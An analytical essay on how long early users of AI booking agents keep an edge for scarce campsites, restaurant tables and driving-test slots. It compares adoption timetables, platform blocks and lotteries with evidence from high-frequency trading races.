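The advantage of having an AI booking agent can end in three ways. Other people competing for the same slots can get agents, the provider or its booking platform can block agents, or the provider can stop giving slots to whoever books first. These changes take different amounts of time and affect manual bookers differently. If the campground with 100 sites blocks every agent or holds a lottery, all 1,000 campers go back to a 10% chance. If nearly everyone gets an agent, those with agents also end up close to 10%, but anyone who still books by hand has no chance.

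### When other people get agents

Suppose that 1% of the campers have agents now and that this share doubles every six months. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The time it takes to reach a given adoption share is

months = 6 × log₂(adoption share / starting share).

| Months from now | Adoption share (p) | Agent user's chance | Manual booker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 9.1% |
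| 14 | 5% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 34 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 10% | – |

Manual bookers' chance of success falls from 10% to 5% over about 14 months, then to zero in less than six more. Competition among agent users doesn't reduce their own chances until month 20.

Getting an agent early is worth a lot on this timetable. If the campground has one release a month, someone who has an agent from the start can expect to win about 28 sites over the 40 months. Someone who books by hand for 20 months and then gets an agent can expect between nine and ten. Someone who never gets one can expect 1.3 sites, compared with four if nobody had agents.

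The dates depend on how scarce the slots are and how many people have agents at the start.

| Starting share | Manual bookers reach zero if S/N is 2% | If S/N is 10% | If S/N is 30% | Half of competitors have agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 months | 40 months | 49 months | 54 months |
| 1% | 6 months | 20 months | 29 months | 34 months |
| 5% | Already there | 6 months | 16 months | 20 months |

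Manual bookers are shut out sooner when slots are scarcer, but the last column stays the same, because once half of the competitors have agents, an agent user has twice the chance that everyone had before agents existed, whether that was 2% or 30%. If the starting share of agent users is ten times as high, every date comes 20 months earlier, so a fashionable restaurant may reach each stage well before the country as a whole.

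The advantage shrinks faster for a cancelled table than for the campground, because there is only one slot. In the earlier race against 40 manual bookers, the only agent user had a 91% chance of getting the table, and a second agent cut that to 47%. If the number of agents doubles every six months, the first user's chance roughly halves in six months, while an agent user at the campground still has a 100% chance after 20 months.

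### How fast is adoption really growing?

The six-month doubling time is a guess. PYMNTS reported that the number of diners OpenTable seated through AI tools grew 17-fold, which is a doubling about every three months. At that rate, a manual booker's chance of getting a campsite would fall to zero after 10 months, and an agent user's chance would fall to 20% after 17. But OpenTable's figure covers all its restaurants, most of which probably had tables to spare, and very few diners were seated through AI tools at first.

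TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use of agents at the three companies and describes users as unwilling to be "hyper-efficient at fun." This is compatible with OpenTable's 17-fold growth, which may have started from a very small number. Rides and takeaway meals also rarely run out, so buyers have little reason to order faster.

Adoption could also be much slower. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who use chatbots roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. If agents spread through the campground's customers at that rate, going from 1% to 10% would take more than six and a half years.

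OpenTable's next figures should narrow the range. EconoTimes reported that OpenTable seated 190,000 diners through ChatGPT in September. Leaving aside seasonal changes, the monthly figure would reach 380,000 in March 2027 if it doubles every six months, and 760,000 if it doubles every three.

Adoption also can't keep doubling until everyone has an agent, because the keenest people get one first. A more realistic curve doubles the ratio of people with agents to people without. Starting from 1%, adoption then reaches 10% after 21 months, 50% after 40 and 90% after 59. This barely changes the early timetable, but the agent users' advantage lasts nearly two years longer.

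Adoption may also stop well before everyone uses an agent. Two-thirds of Americans who never use chatbots think they are unlikely to start within a year, and many people who do use one don't want it to act for them. If adoption stalled at 40%, the advantage would last, because each agent user at the campground would keep a 25% chance and manual bookers would stay at zero.

### What happened when everyone in trading got faster

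Even if everyone has an agent, some agents may be faster than others. In financial trading, where competition on speed has been measured best, the advantage moved to whoever was fastest at the time.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York, both of which follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price moves in one city, the other takes an instant to follow, and a fast enough trader can profit by buying the cheaper investment and selling the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only seven in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed about the same.

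A trading program that needed 50 milliseconds was fast enough to catch a typical arbitrage opportunity in 2005 but seven times too slow in 2011. Firms therefore had to keep spending to keep up. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. The cable cost an estimated $300 million, and microwave links were soon faster.

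The profit persisted despite competition because exchanges process orders one at a time. However fast the firms become, one order still arrives first, and each new price movement starts another race.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. They used 2.2 billion messages between firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Ordinary trading records show only who won, but these messages included failed attempts, so they also showed who lost. A booking platform that recorded failed clicks could study its own races the same way.

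Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had about one race per minute, and races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which the price can change), but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that these races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of both wins and losses, so the fastest firms were mostly racing each other. Other investors paid for these races through slightly worse prices, equivalent to a tax of about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

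### Fast and slow traders in the same market

Fast trading has benefits too, as Biais, Foucault and Moinas explain in *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (2015). In their model, a fast connection helps an investor find a good price among many exchanges, so more worthwhile trades take place. But fast traders also see new information first, which makes trading riskier for everyone else. Firms ignore this harm when deciding whether to buy speed, so they buy too much of it. In the model, investment can also come in waves, when firms buy faster technology just to keep up.

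In some versions of the model, the advantage of being fast grows as more traders become fast. The market can then settle with either nobody fast or everybody fast, according to the lecture slides *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2020). Similarly, in the campground with 900 sites for 1,000 people, a $20 agent became worth buying only once half the campers had one. Where there are almost enough slots for everyone, adoption could therefore stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

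Biais and colleagues find that banning fast traders is worse than having two kinds of market, one that admits them and one that doesn't. A single market with a tax on investment in speed is better still. The argument only partly applies to booking, because faster agents increase the supply of campsites only when they fill late cancellations. A campground could borrow the idea of two markets by assigning its 100 sites by lottery and leaving last-minute cancellations to whoever books first.

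Budish and colleagues recommend that exchanges use frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals can use that lead only when news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, or one time in 1,000. Even then, if several fast firms want the same trade, they have to compete on price instead of speed. Batch allocation of appointments applies the same principle, with a draw instead of a price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

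### Where the comparison with trading fails

Six trading firms could win more than 80% of the races because each firm wants to win every race. A camper wants one site, so the six campers with the fastest agents would take only six of the 100 sites. Trading is a better guide to resellers than to campers, because resellers also want as many wins as they can get.

Tiny differences in speed also matter less on a booking site than in trading. Suppose two agents each take between one and three seconds to book, depending on the connection and how busy the site is. If one is half a second faster on average, it beats the other 72% of the time. If it is a twentieth of a second faster, it wins only 52% of the time. That would be an enormous lead in trading, but on a booking site random delays would outweigh it, and which agent user got the booking would be close to random.

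A camper also wouldn't spend much on speed for one race a month, but an AI company might, because it can spread the cost over millions of users. If two companies each had 500 of the 1,000 campers as customers and one company's agents were always faster, its users would get all the sites, and each would have a 20% chance of getting one. Campers would then switch to the faster company until its rival caught up. This competition between companies is the most likely way for booking to resemble trading, and it would make the advantage last after everyone had an agent.

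The comparison with trading understates the harm of speed in booking in one respect, because a slow investor can still trade at a slightly worse price, while a slow camper gets no campsite.

Once nearly everyone had an agent, the early adopters' advantage would probably shrink much more in booking than it did in trading, but the trading evidence is a reason not to assume it would disappear. Early adopters might keep some of their lead if they always had the fastest agent, but would lose it if they never upgraded.

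### When a platform blocks agents

A platform can block an agent long before many people have one. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it 12 days later. In the campground illustration, adoption would have risen from 1% to only 1.05% in that time. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). OpenAI's Dots appeared on 29 September, and less than three weeks later The Verge cited reports that Dots couldn't use Amazon either, in an article quoted on the news site Slashdot.

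Travel and restaurant companies have taken between 12 days and a few months to act against booking agents. In August, the month ChatGPT began booking tables, Resy penalized the investor who wanted a table at 4 Charles. In November, United banned agents from booking flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). By the end of that month, Faisal was describing a complete ban on bots at Resy.

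Most of these companies don't hand out scarce slots, however. Amazon, for example, can usually sell another copy of the same product. Resy is the most similar to a campground or clinic, and the case that drew attention there involved hundreds of checks an hour. An agent that makes one quick booking when tables are released attracts much less notice.

A block may also be temporary. By early October, Meta had agreed with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that Muse could shop on their sites, according to The Verge, so companies can open their sites to agents as quickly as they close them. Developers can get around a block too. Bot makers got past one key defense on Britain's driving test site within a day.

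If an agent worked for three out of four monthly releases and its user booked by hand for the other, her average chance at the campground would still be about 77% while few people had agents. If it worked for only one in four, her average would be about 32%. A block would therefore have to stop agents in most months to remove most of the advantage.

Lawsuits are slower than technical blocks. Nine months after suing Perplexity, Amazon still had no court order in force to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant off its site.

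### When the provider changes the rule

A lottery is slower to arrive than a block, but it lasts longer because it works even against agents the provider can't recognize.

There seem to be no systematic figures on how long providers take to change their allocation rules, and individual cases vary widely. Yosemite introduced its Half Dome lottery in 2012, a year after people resold permits. Britain's driving test agency began struggling with bots soon after tests resumed in about 2021, and it doesn't expect to finish replacing its booking system until 2030. In these cases, a new rule takes about one to nine years, compared with days or months for a block.

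Stock exchanges have also been slow to change. Budish and colleagues published their case for batch auctions in 2015, and six years later Aquilina and colleagues were still estimating what the change would save. One reason is that exchanges make their money from selling data and speed rather than trading fees, according to a talk summary from the venture capital firm a16z crypto. That weakens their incentive to adopt a design that makes speed less valuable.

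Booking platforms could also develop a financial interest in keeping the race going. If Resy or OpenTable charged AI companies for faster notice of cancelled tables, a lottery would cost them that income. Neither appears to sell faster notice now.

Restaurants have shown little sign of abandoning timed release. Julius' Castle in San Francisco was still opening a month of tables at once in November 2026, when Barmann tried to book there. Restaurants are more likely to start with cancellation fees, but Barmann reports that some customers now respond to a fee with a multi-page email, written as if by a lawyer, that disputes whether it is legal.

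### Which clock runs out first?

The answer differs by type of slot. The confidence levels are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Type of slot | What probably ends the advantage first | When | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous restaurant, cancelled tables | Platform blocks agents that check constantly | Within months, already happening at Resy | Fairly high |
| Famous restaurant, timed release | Other diners get agents | One to four years | Low |
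| Ordinary restaurant | Other diners get agents, but there is little advantage to lose | Hardly matters | High that the advantage is small |
| Popular public campsite | Campground introduces a lottery | Two to three years | Low |
| Public appointment with an identity check | Agency bans or blocks agents | Already for commercial driving test finders, years elsewhere | Moderate for commercial services, low for personal agents |

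At a famous restaurant, an agent catches cancellations mainly by checking constantly, which is also the behavior a platform can detect most easily. When tables are released at a set time, a single request from the user's own browser is much harder to distinguish from a fast human's. A restaurant that sells out anyway has little reason to hold a lottery, so the advantage may last until enough rivals have agents. That could happen sooner than at a campground, because people who try to get these tables are probably more likely than average to have an agent already.

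The campsite is the hardest case to predict. A public campground would probably act only after people complained. On the six-month doubling timetable, manual bookers' chances halve after 14 months. If complaints become common then and a lottery takes another year, as at Half Dome, it would start in month 26. By then, manual bookers' chances would have been zero for six months, and an agent user's chance would be eight months from falling to 20%. If the campground took as long as the driving test agency, nearly everyone who wanted an agent would have one before it acted.

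Public agencies can move faster if they already check identities, because they can then run a fair draw without changing much else. But Britain's ban on cancellation finders took effect about five years after driving tests resumed, and it may not stop an AI agent that works through a learner's own account without drawing attention. That learner could keep the advantage until the agency's new system offers early slots to people who have asked for them.
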